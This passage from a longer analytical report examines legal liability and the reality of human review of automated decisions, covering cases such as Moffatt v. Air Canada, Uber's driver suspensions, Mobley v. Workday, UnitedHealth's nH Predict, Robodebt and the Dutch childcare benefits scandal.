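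The hearing doesn't help the roughly 20 wrongly flagged claimants who don't appeal. Green makes this objection to a right to human review after the decision, arguing that many people lack the knowledge or means to use it and that even those who win may already have been harmed. A hearing is also of little use if the officer can't change the result.

The two positions are closer than they seem, since Green doesn't propose removing people from decisions. An agency could accept that its officers will miss most errors, measure and reduce the software's mistakes by other means, and still give every claimant a person to talk to. But it should not tell the public that this person makes an unreliable system safe. The EDPS likewise warns that human oversight can lead both claimants and deployers to expect, without good reason, that someone will always notice when something goes wrong.

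### Careless people and their employers

If nobody notices the error and the claimant sues for negligence, they generally have to show that someone owed them a duty of care, acted less carefully than a reasonable person would have, and so caused a loss that the law compensates. The careless person may be the officer, the manager who set the time limit for each file, or a developer who knew the software misread loans and told nobody.

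A claimant who has never seen the officer's screen will find it hard to prove any of this. Many courts also restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses and claims against public bodies, so the claimant may get no compensation for the missed rent even if the officer was obviously careless.

An officer who does lose such a case will rarely pay. Under vicarious liability, an employer must pay for wrongs employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong itself. English law lets the employer recover the money from the employee in some cases, but employers seldom try. Vicarious liability applies only when an employee was at fault, so the employer is not vicariously liable if every officer acted reasonably and only the software was wrong.

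A Canadian tribunal has treated a chatbot's statement as the company's own. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could buy a ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. Another page on the airline's website said he could not, and Air Canada refused to pay. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". It found that the airline had been negligent in not making sure the chatbot was accurate, and ordered it to pay Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

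The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. But its reasoning would weaken the defence of any deployer that tells a claimant "the system made a mistake". Air Canada chose to use the chatbot to answer customers, just as the benefits agency chooses to stop payments automatically on the basis of a flag.

In the EU, people can also claim compensation under the GDPR for financial or other damage caused by a breach. The organisation avoids liability only if it proves that it was in no way responsible. If the agency's officers approved an unlawful automated decision without properly reviewing it, the missed rent could count as damage.

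### Defective software

The developer may be liable even if it was careful. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, software, including AI, counts as a product. A manufacturer must pay for certain kinds of harm that a defective product causes, and the injured person doesn't have to prove fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. One wrong output doesn't prove a defect, since even a good diagnostic system misses some tumours.

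The directive also makes cases easier to prove. As Bauer notes, courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and in some circumstances they presume that the product was defective or that it caused the harm. One of those presumptions applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, though the manufacturer can try to rebut it.

The directive requires courts to take into account a product's ability to keep learning after its sale, and a manufacturer that still controls the product through updates can't escape liability by showing that the defect appeared later. This weakens the excuse that Matthias gave the maker of his adaptive lift. The executive who missed a meeting would still get nothing, however, because the directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and loss of personal data, but not purely financial loss.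 For the same reason, the benefit claimant couldn't recover rent arrears under it, although a claimant made ill by the wrong decision might get compensation.

A human reviewer doesn't protect the manufacturer from the victim's claim. If a defective AI misses a tumour and the doctor checking it misses the tumour too, the developer's liability to the patient stays the same, because the directive doesn't allow a reduction for someone else's mistake. The developer may then ask the hospital to contribute, if national law allows it. In the driving experiments of Awad and colleagues, by contrast, participants blamed the machine less when it had a human backup.

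In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people whose claims depend on fault. It would have made it easier for them to obtain evidence and to link a careless act to an AI system's output. According to Bauer, the Commission dropped the proposal from its work programme in February 2025, and no replacement is planned. A claimant with a purely financial loss therefore has to rely on national negligence law, the GDPR or whatever the agency discloses under Article 86.

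### When a driver shares control with the car

American juries can divide the cost between a driver and a manufacturer. In 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot drove through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked car while the driver was looking for his dropped phone. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the parked car, and badly injured her boyfriend. Tesla argued that the driver alone was at fault, partly because his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla had oversold Autopilot and let drivers use it on roads it was not designed for.

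In August 2025 the jury assigned 67 per cent of the responsibility to the driver and 33 per cent to Tesla. It valued the harm at $129 million, making Tesla's share about $43 million, and ordered Tesla to pay another $200 million in punitive damages. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026. The jury treated the driver's inattention as serious but not as a complete defence for Tesla. No jury ever considered whether Uber had such a defence in the case involving its test car.

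The UK has tried to settle in advance what the driver is responsible for. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a person in the driving seat of an authorised self-driving car is a "user-in-charge" and is generally not criminally liable for how the car drives itself. The company behind the self-driving system answers to the regulator for how the car drives, while the user remains responsible for matters such as insurance and roadworthiness. A 2018 act makes the insurer pay the victim first and lets it recover the money from whoever was at fault, including the manufacturer.

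The protection ends when the car has asked the user to take over and the time allowed has run out. The user doesn't have to watch the road, but must stay fit to respond to that request. This is much fairer than holding someone responsible for a machine they have to watch for hours. It also makes the length of the handover critical, as with the autopilots Elish discusses. If the regulator allows too little time, the user may again take the blame for a situation nobody could have handled.

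The act covers only vehicles that the government has authorised as self-driving, so it would not protect the driver of a car like the one in Key Largo. The government has said it aims to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027.

### Charging whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply

These rules put the cost of harm on different people, and they can be compared using economics. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for placing the cost of an accident on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party who can prevent it at the lowest cost. That party will then take precautions that cost less than the harm and skip those that cost more.

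Suppose the benefits agency stops 10,000 payments a year, 300 of them wrongly, and each wrongful stop does £2,000 of harm. The officers, the agency and the developer could each do something about it:

| Who acts | Precaution | Yearly cost | Wrongful stops prevented | Cost per stop prevented |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Officers | Spend an extra half-hour on each file | £125,000 | 150 | £833 |
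| Agency | Ask claimants for documents before stopping payment | £60,000 | 150 | £400 |
| Developer | Correct how the software reads loans | £30,000 | 200 | £150 |

Taking all three precautions would waste money, even though each one alone costs less than the £2,000 of harm it prevents. The developer's correction leaves only 100 wrongful stops. If the agency's letters prevent half of those, they cost £1,200 per stop prevented, which is still worthwhile. The officers' extra half-hour would then prevent half of the remaining 50, at £5,000 per stop prevented, and the money would be better spent elsewhere. The figures are invented, but the pattern is probably common, because officers have to repeat their precaution for every file and the developer corrects the software once.

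Charging the officer has other drawbacks. An officer can't afford to compensate someone fully for an eviction, and so has less reason to prevent one than the law intends. Because the officer also gains nothing from the money the software saves, heavy personal liability would encourage them to pick whichever option is less likely to lead to a claim, as with the lopsided reprimands discussed earlier. Individual officers should still answer for skipping precautions that take almost no effort, such as opening a document already on the screen.

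The deployer is usually a better party to hold liable by default. It sets the threshold and the workload, decides whether claimants get a warning, and can pay. It can choose a different developer or negotiate for better software. A claimant who can sue the deployer doesn't have to work out who made the mistake. Vicarious liability, the GDPR and the *Moffatt* decision all broadly support this approach.

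The deployer can do less about faults hidden in the training data or the design. If ten agencies use the same software, the developer can correct a fault once and split the cost among them, whereas agencies acting alone would each have to discover it. This is a good reason to let victims sue the developer directly for defects, or at least to let the agency recover its losses from it. A developer that learns of problems only through complaints also needs deployers to report them, as the AI Act requires for serious incidents.

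Sharing liability keeps both of them careful only if the shares are large enough. A developer that expects to pay a third of each £2,000 loss has reason to make corrections that cost up to £667 for each wrongful stop they prevent. It has no such reason to make a £1,000 correction, even though that would cost less than the loss it prevents. The incentive is weaker still when some victims never sue. If only half of victims win compensation, each award has to be twice the harm for the company to bear the full cost. This is one economic argument for punitive damages, although a jury that wants to punish a company may not consider how many other victims went uncompensated.

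Contracts can put the cost somewhere else again. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, considers a firm that sells AI-produced work and promises that competent people stand behind it. Clients can't see whether those people still have the skill to step in, but the firm can pledge to pay a sum, *L*, if the work fails. If the client would lose *v* and can prove the failure with probability *θ*, the pledge covers the client's expected loss only when

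*L* ≥ *v*/*θ*

If the client has an even chance of proving the failure, the firm must promise at least twice the loss. Only a firm that has kept up its reviewers' skills can afford this, because it will seldom have to pay. The pledge therefore gives clients information that a training certificate doesn't. If the client checks the work with the same AI model that produced it, the check may repeat the original mistake, so *θ*, the chance of proving the failure, falls and the pledge has to be larger.

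Courts may refuse to enforce a promise to pay much more than the actual loss. English courts will enforce one if the sum is not out of proportion to a legitimate interest, but Bauer knows of no court that has recognised maintaining human skill as such an interest. The firm also has to be able to pay. Insurers began to exclude generative AI from some policies in January 2026, which leaves many firms with only their own capital to pay from.

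## Automated decisions at work

Workers can be subject to automated decisions or responsible for approving them. Those subject to them include job applicants, delivery riders whose app stops offering them jobs, shop staff whose hours come from scheduling software, and drivers whose pay is set by an algorithm. A benefits officer's job is to approve the software's recommendations. A recruiter can be in both positions, because they may accept or reject the software's ranking of applicants while another program counts how many applications they clear in a day.

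Targets, staffing and discipline largely determine whether either side can challenge the machine's decision. Suppose a delivery company gets 600 complaints a day about suspended accounts and employs five people to handle them. In an eight-hour day, they have four minutes for each complaint. If the company judges them by how many complaints they close, they have a reason to uphold a suspension rather than take the time to phone the rider. Reprimands for reinstating a fraudster would further discourage them from lifting suspensions, as with the benefits officer. The rider's right to complain and the staff's authority to reinstate then make little difference.

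### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on four drivers whose accounts Uber had permanently closed for alleged fraud. According to *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber's software looked for fraud using dozens of rules, and two members of the company's risk team then made the final decision. Internal protocols required them to consider facts beyond what the software supplied. De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* explains that a lower court had found this process sufficient in 2021, partly because both employees had to agree.

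The appeal court disagreed in three of the four cases. It held that Uber had not shown the review to be "much more than a purely symbolic act", as quoted in TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling*. Uber had not made clear what qualifications or knowledge its reviewers in Kraków, Poland, had. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that Uber also gave no examples of the team contacting a driver after a temporary block and then deciding based on the conversation. The three closures therefore counted as solely automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed them before closing their account, which made real human involvement plausible.

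Uber lost because it described a procedure but offered little evidence of what anyone had done in these cases. The court did not find that the reviewers had never read the files. Requiring two people to agree can be a safeguard. If each independently recognises 30 per cent of wrong fraud flags, at least one will object to 51 per cent. If the second reviewer copies the first, the figure stays at 30 per cent, and the protocol does not show whether this happened.

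An interview is better evidence because the driver can supply facts that the software lacks, but it doesn't prove that the interviewer was willing or able to change the result. Uber maintained that its reviews were meaningful and that the rulings concerned only a few drivers whose accounts it had closed between 2018 and 2020.

Two linked rulings the same day concerned what Uber and a rival, Ola Cabs, had to tell drivers about their algorithms. Ola used "fraud probability scores" and profiles of drivers' earnings when allocating work. Uber's software set fares, and the court reasoned that although each fare is minor, together they determine a driver's income. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, explains that the companies had to disclose the factors behind a decision and their approximate weight, and could not withhold everything as a trade secret.

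Metikoš objects that the court limited this right to fully automated decisions. If a person properly reviewed a driver's case, the driver may get no explanation of the algorithm, even if the algorithm largely determined the outcome. Austria's data protection authority had taken a broader view in 2020.

The drivers who won had to go back to court, and in October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court found that Uber had still not properly explained its decisions to two of them. By then, penalties had reached €584,000 and were growing by €4,000 a day, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*. Silicon Republic's *Uber fined for failing to explain AI firing of drivers* reported that the court accepted Uber's explanation to a third driver.

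### Suspended first, reviewed later

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over incidents between 2018 and 2022, after a complaint on behalf of 171 French drivers. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* says Uber's systems automatically suspended drivers suspected of fraud, and temporarily or permanently removed those with low customer ratings. The regulator found what CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) calls a "complete absence of human intervention", whereas the 2023 dispute was about how much the human reviewers did.

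Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final judgment. Uber says that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it never automated permanent removals, according to Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. It also calls the fine disproportionate, saying it removed only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure leaves out temporary suspensions, which are a large part of the case. A temporary suspension may still do lasting harm, because a driver's rent can come due before anyone reviews the decision.

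The fine does not replace the drivers' lost income. Sterling reports that PersonalData.io, a digital rights group that helped them, is preparing a separate claim for compensation.

Drivers have also gone to court over pay. In September 2026, a foundation linked to the campaign group Worker Info Exchange brought a collective action in Amsterdam for drivers in seven countries, according to TaxiPoint's *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay*. The foundation alleges that Uber's algorithm sets pay and allocates work without human involvement, which Uber "categorically rejected", according to MLex's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over AI pay algorithm for drivers* (2026). Drivers say the algorithm offers less for a return journey after a long trip because it calculates that they won't want to drive home without a passenger.

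If the drivers win, Uber would have to put people in charge of the pricing rules, check the resulting pay for unintended patterns, and let drivers dispute individual fares afterwards, because an employee can hardly approve every fare while a passenger waits.

### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, combines these approaches. It covers people who get work through apps, about 43 million in the EU according to Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*. Its provisions on oversight and review work as follows:

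- **Decisions only a person may make.** A human being must decide to restrict, suspend or terminate an account, or to do anything equally damaging.
- **Oversight of the system.** At least every two years, with workers' representatives involved, the company must evaluate how automated decisions affect people. If it finds a high risk of discrimination, it must change the system or stop using it.
- **Reviewers.** The company must employ enough people with the competence, training and authority to override the system, and may not dismiss or discipline them for doing that job.
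- **Explanation and review.** Workers can get an explanation of decisions that a system made or supported. They can ask for a review of the most serious ones and must get a reasoned answer within two weeks. If the decision violated their rights, the company must correct it or, where it can't, compensate them.

The first rule by itself would have changed little in the 2023 case, because the two employees in Kraków were human. The rule about reviewers is more useful because it gives some protection to an employee who reinstates a driver against the software's advice, if the driver is later found to have committed fraud. The right to an explanation also fills the gap that Metikoš identified, since it covers decisions that software only supported.

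These rights extend to people who are genuinely self-employed. That matters because, as *The EU Platform Work Directive* (Bastiaansen and Bruccoleri, 2026) reports, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held in January 2026 that Uber drivers were independent contractors. The directive separately requires countries to presume, in certain circumstances, that a platform worker is an employee, though the company can rebut this presumption.

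Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* that all but four missed it. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli had counted three countries with laws in place (Italy, Slovakia and Estonia), and about half of the other 24 were debating bills. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, which Haász (2026) lists with those three in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*. Workers elsewhere generally can't enforce the directive against a private company until their country writes it into law. A suspended rider in France, where the government was still drafting its bill, therefore has to rely mainly on the GDPR.

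### Managers who correct the score, or act on it

Warehouse workers see their managers every day, unlike app workers, who may never meet one. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) is a two-year study of Amazon warehouses in the United States, based on workers' online communities and interviews with 16 workers. Scanners and barcodes record what each person does, and software calculates a rate from the records. The records often differ from the work people actually did, and a person then has to sort out the difference.

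Suppose a packer handles 570 items in nine and a half hours, meeting the target rate of 60 an hour, and spends another half-hour clearing up a spill. The packer scans nothing while cleaning, so the system divides 570 by ten hours and reports 57 an hour, 5 per cent below target. A manager who saw the spill can take the cleaning into account and soften the system's assessment, but one who didn't see it, or who has a reason to get rid of the worker, can use the same figure as grounds for a warning. Earlier research cited by Cheon and Erickson found that managers do use such scores as a basis for discipline and dismissal.

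The manager therefore has real power to override, which can help or hurt the worker. That power also depends on staffing, since a manager supervising 100 people will miss most of the spills. Workers resist in their own ways, with what they call "tricks". Cheon and Erickson compare these to the games that factory workers once played to get through dull shifts. The games gave those workers some satisfaction but also tied them to management's targets. Tricks may protect a worker from an unfair rate, but they don't correct the record, and they give managers a reason to distrust it.

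Sixteen interviews can't show how often managers soften or strengthen a score, and people who post about their jobs online may be unusually dissatisfied. The study is better evidence of how the system works than of how fair the average manager is.

### Recruiters and lenders who put the company first

Some reviewers don't challenge a machine because they think their employer wouldn't want them to. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of applicants. Some worked alone, some had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and others from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers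 told participants which kind they had, and warned that relying on the generic one might lead them to discriminate.

Participants were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one, but they followed neither closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. The advice still affected their choices. Participants working alone favoured women, but this bias disappeared with the fair AI and became a bias against women with the generic AI. The fair AI did not reduce nationality bias, and participants also overrode it in favour of the kinds of applicants they preferred.

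The payment scheme may help explain this, because participants earned more if the person they chose performed well in a test or repaid more money. The generic AI was more accurate than the fair one in the researchers' checks (about 91 per cent against 84 per cent for hiring), so correcting the generic AI's discrimination could cost participants money. Real recruiters and lenders often face a similar conflict when their employer rewards performance and nobody measures discrimination.

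Gaudeul and colleagues then interviewed 13 volunteers from the experiment. The interviewees saw their role as representing their employer, were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, and put the company's interests above their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override and for feedback on how their decisions turned out, which suggests that at least some of them would act differently if their employers asked them to. The interviewees may not be typical of the 1,411 participants, let alone of their professions.

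### Can the software's supplier answer for discrimination?

A rejected applicant usually doesn't know whether a recruiter or a program turned them down. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday, an American company whose software many employers use to handle applications. He got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied. In 2023 he sued Workday, rather than the employers, for discrimination.

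Workday replied that it only supplies software and that its customers make hiring decisions. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco let the main part of *Mobley v. Workday* go ahead. She rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, but held that it could be liable as the employers' agent if, as Mobley alleged, they had delegated to it the traditional task of screening out applicants. She wrote that treating software differently from a human decision-maker "would potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era". She dismissed the claim that Workday had discriminated on purpose, leaving the claim of *disparate impact*, which is that a neutral-looking practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification.

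In May 2025, the judge allowed Mobley to invite other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age discrimination claim. She found the applicants similar enough to proceed together for the time being, though Workday could later ask her to reconsider. The group could be very large, since Workday told the court that employers had used its software to reject 1.1 billion applications in the period concerned.

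Neither ruling found that the software discriminates. To win, the applicants have to show that Workday's tools, rather than criteria chosen by each employer, caused the disadvantage. But the 2024 ruling makes it harder for the supplier to cite the employer's formal authority while the employer blames the software. Without it, Mobley would have had to sue more than 100 employers separately, none of which could see the pattern across all his applications.

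### American rules on automated hiring

American rules differ on whether they still apply when a human reviews the decision. Illinois's rules, in force since January 2026, apply even with a human reviewer. They bar employers from using AI in hiring, promotion or dismissal in a way that has a discriminatory effect, and require them to tell people when they use it for such decisions. California's civil rights regulations, in force since October 2025, also cover software that only "facilitates" a human decision. They require employers to keep the relevant records for four years, and their definition of an employer's agent could include a supplier such as Workday.

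From January 2027, California's privacy regulations require larger businesses to give people notice and certain rights when technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in a significant decision, such as hiring or dismissal. These duties don't apply if the person deciding knows how to interpret the output, considers it alongside other relevant information, and has authority to change the result. This is a much better definition of human involvement than a signature, but a business could still meet it on paper while giving reviewers too little time, such as four minutes per file.

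Since 2023, New York City has required yearly bias audits of hiring tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, but employers judge for themselves whether the rule applies to them. *Null Compliance* (Lucas Wright and colleagues, 2024) examined 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. Some of the others may not have used such tools, but an employer could also decide that its recruiters had enough discretion to put it outside the law, and outsiders could not tell these cases apart.

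Workers in the United States have no general right to human review of a dismissal. In October 2025, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss people. Colorado passed a broader AI law in 2024 but postponed it before it took effect.

### UnitedHealth and the predicted length of stay

Professionals with legal authority to disagree with a machine can also come under pressure to follow it. UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, runs private plans under Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. Its subsidiary naviHealth used a program called nH Predict, which compares patients with similar past patients and estimates how long each will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital.

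In November 2023, patients' families filed *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* in a federal court in Minnesota. They allege that the company used nH Predict's estimates in place of doctors' judgement to cut off payment for care, and that it disciplined or dismissed staff who departed from them. UnitedHealth denies this, saying that nH Predict is a guide for planning care and that medical directors make coverage decisions under Medicare's criteria.

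The news site STAT reported in 2023, based on internal documents and interviews with former staff, that managers had told naviHealth's case managers to keep patients' stays within 3 per cent of the predicted length, and later within 1 per cent. One per cent of a 20-day stay is less than five hours. The target presumably applied to averages, in which case a case manager who obtained two extra days for one patient would have had to offset them with shorter stays for others. Such a target makes the prediction close to a rule. A doctor may still sign each denial, but the file the doctor sees was prepared by a case manager with a strong reason to agree with the prediction.

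The complaint's best-known figure is an alleged error rate of 90 per cent, which is the share of appealed denials that were overturned. The complaint also says that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appeal. Out of 100,000 denials, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals. The other 99,800 denials might be mostly right, if only patients with strong cases appeal, or mostly wrong, if sick people rarely have the strength to appeal. The figure is evidence that the appeals were worth making, but it doesn't measure the program's accuracy.

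In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law displaces them, but he allowed two based on the insurance contract to proceed. UnitedHealth's policy documents said that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, so the families can argue that the company broke its promise by letting an algorithm in effect make them. The judge had to assume at that stage that the allegations were true, so he did not rule on whether they were. His ruling makes the difference between amplification and pass-through a question of contract. To settle it, a court would need to know what the physicians read, how long they took and what happened to those who disagreed.

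In October 2024 the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported that UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance arm, had refused 10.9 per cent of requests for this kind of care in 2020 and 22.7 per cent in 2022. It made no finding about the algorithm's role in these refusals. The increase is consistent with the families' account but could also have other causes, such as changes in policy or in the requests.

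### Who can override and who bears the error

| Case | Who can override | Who is measured, and on what | Who bears an error first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uber's account closures, 2023 ruling | Two risk-team employees, at least on paper | Drivers, on signs of fraud | The driver, who loses income |
| Amazon warehouses | The manager | Workers, on their pace | The worker, who risks a warning or dismissal |
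| Recruiters and lenders in the experiment | The recruiter or lender | The same person, on how well the chosen applicants perform | The rejected applicant |
| Workday | The employer, if it looks at rejected applications | Applicants, on how well they match the job | The applicant, unless the employer or Workday has to pay |
| UnitedHealth | Medical directors, according to the company | Case managers, allegedly on keeping to the predicted stay | The patient, who pays or goes without care |

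In each of these cases, the error first affects the driver, applicant or patient, rather than the person who can override the decision. That person learns of the error only if someone affected complains, and most of them probably don't. As with wrongly stopped benefits, an employer that wants to know about errors that nobody reports has to look for them itself.

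## Automated decisions by public authorities

A claimant whose benefit stops has no other agency to apply to, whereas a driver whom Uber suspends can try another app. The state can also enforce its own mistakes by deducting an alleged debt from later payments, taking a tax refund or prosecuting. Public law therefore gives officials duties that most companies don't have. Officials must make the decisions the law assigns to them, find out enough to make them properly and, in many cases, give reasons.

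Lord Sales (2025), in *AI and Public Law*, notes that English law has no general duty to give reasons, although statutes often require them, as do courts when fairness requires it. Sales is a UK Supreme Court justice, but he gave his views on AI in a lecture, so they don't bind other courts.

### Taking advice without surrendering the decision

When Parliament gives a decision to a particular person, that person can't simply pass it to someone else. Ministers are an exception, since their officials may decide in their name, but Sales warns against assuming that this exception extends to software. An agency that wants to automate a decision completely must first ask whether it has the legal power to do so.

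A public authority may take advice, but it acts unlawfully if it follows that advice automatically. In a 1970 case, the housing minister refused permission for a gravel pit because the agriculture minister objected. The court quashed the refusal because the housing minister had in effect let a colleague decide. An authority may also adopt a general policy if it is still willing to listen to someone who asks for an exception. The benefits agency can therefore tell officers that a flag normally justifies stopping a payment, but it cannot tell them to ignore a claimant's evidence that the flag is wrong.

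Sales suggests that using an automated system could be lawful if the official can show meaningful oversight, has the authority and competence to change the decision, and has considered all the relevant data. An officer with time to check only 13 of 200 flagged files would struggle to show this for the other 187. Sales also sees value in consistency, since people in the same position have some claim to the same treatment. So using software to apply a policy evenly can be lawful, as long as someone can still depart from the policy.

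### The duty to inquire

An officer who makes a decision personally may still know too little to make it. The leading English case on this point began in Tameside, near Manchester, where the council had agreed to replace its selective grammar schools. Voters then elected a new council that wanted to keep them. Teachers were threatening not to cooperate, so the education secretary doubted that the new council could select pupils before term started. He ordered it to follow the old plan.

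The House of Lords ruled against the education secretary. Lord Diplock asked whether he had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The education secretary should have asked whether the difficulties made it unreasonable for the council to go ahead, not whether its selection procedure was satisfactory. He also had not found out whether the council could manage without the teachers.

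Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, applies this duty to AI advice. Huq argues that if a recommendation materially influences a decision, the authority should inquire into the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case, and inquire further the more it relies on the system. The benefits officer should ask whether the evidence justifies stopping this payment. To answer that, the officer may need to know how often flags are wrong and whether anyone tested the software on claims of this kind. An officer can't find that out alone, so the agency would have to run the tests and pass on the results.

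The duty to inquire is weaker than it sounds. In a 2014 case about where to rebury King Richard III, the High Court held that the authority itself mainly decides how far to inquire, and that a court should intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. The legal scholar Paul Craig, whom Huq cites, doubts that this standard is strict enough for AI. Huq thinks it is, because once an authority depends on a system, information about the system's reliability becomes central to a rational decision. On that view, an agency that had never measured how often its system raised false flags would risk losing in court, but one that had run a modest test would probably win, even if a better test would have exposed the fault.

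Claimants would also find a breach hard to prove. Judicial review, the procedure for challenging official decisions in court, normally relies on written evidence, without cross-examination or orders to hand over documents. Sales expects cases about automated systems to need more expert evidence and perhaps confidential access to code, which would make them slower and more expensive.

Diplock's first question is also useful outside English law. In three of the worst recent failures in public administration, officials relied on a computer and asked the wrong question.

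### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from 2015 to 2019 and tried to recover benefit overpayments. Its software compared the annual income employers had reported to the tax office with the income people had reported each fortnight while on benefits. If the figures didn't match and the person didn't resolve the discrepancy, the software spread the annual income evenly over the year. Peter Whiteford, who analysed the method for the Royal Commission into the scheme, points out in Austaxpolicy that it assumed stable earnings all year, which is unlikely for casual workers and students.

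Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and spends the other 13 on benefits, correctly reporting no income. The benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150. (These are simplified rules.)

| | What happened | What averaging assumed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Annual income | A$26,000 | A$26,000 |
| Income in each fortnight on benefits | A$0 | A$26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 |
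| Benefit due each fortnight | A$500 | A$500 − 0.5 × A$850 = A$75 |
| Overpayment each fortnight | A$0 | A$425 |
| Debt over 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$5,525 |

Someone who actually earned A$1,000 every fortnight and hid it would owe the A$5,525, but would have the same annual income as the honest student, so officials can't tell the two apart from the annual figure. The software's arithmetic was correct, but it didn't calculate what officials needed to know, which was how much people had earned in each fortnight.

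Under the older process, staff often asked the employer about a mismatch. The new scheme largely left recipients to disprove the debt, although the law required the government to prove it. According to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview held by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, the scheme covered payments back to the 2010–11 financial year, so some people needed payslips that were several years old. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes others who couldn't respond at all because of disability or distress.

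Several people could have stopped the robodebt scheme. Government lawyers advised in 2014 that averaging income would not be lawful without new legislation. Whiteford told ANU Reporter, in *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, that he had warned about it in 2017. Tribunal members repeatedly struck down averaged debts, but each decision cancelled only that person's debt, and the department kept averaging everyone else's income.

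In November 2019, the government conceded in a test case that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. In 2020 it settled a class action and reduced every debt based wholly or partly on averaging to zero, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* puts the unlawful debts at A$1.73 billion, raised against more than 400,000 people. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims.

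In June 2026 a court approved a further robodebt settlement, and the total cost to the government passed A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that the government also planned to exempt compensation for about 125,000 people from tax and income tests. Without the exemption, compensation for an unlawful benefit debt could have reduced a person's benefits.

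The Royal Commission called the scheme "crude and cruel" and referred several people for further investigation. In 2024 a public service inquiry found that 12 current and former officials had breached the code of conduct. The national anti-corruption commission at first declined to investigate the six people referred to it, then reversed that decision in 2025.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

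Dutch parents can claim back part of their childcare costs from the tax authority, which pays in advance and checks later. From 2013 the authority used a model that scored applications for the risk of error and sent the highest-scoring ones to staff. One of its indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the staff got no explanation of a high score, so they had little basis for disagreeing with it.

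The model caused only part of the harm. Many of the worst-affected families came under suspicion because the authority was investigating their childcare agency, regardless of their own risk score. The authority then ruined them by demanding back the whole benefit when they couldn't prove they had paid their full share of the costs. If childcare cost €12,000 a year, the benefit covered €10,000 and a parent could prove paying only €1,800 of the remaining €2,000, a proportionate correction would have been about €167. The authority demanded the full €10,000. It also refused many parents a payment plan because it had labelled them as acting deliberately or with gross negligence.

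Parents had to prove every payment, often without knowing which document the authority considered missing. Going to court didn't help much, because for years the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, agreed that the law required full repayment. In October 2019 it reversed its position and held that the authority could consider proportionality. Until then, an official who thought €10,000 was an absurd penalty for a missing €200 had no recognised power to reduce it, however much information or time they had.

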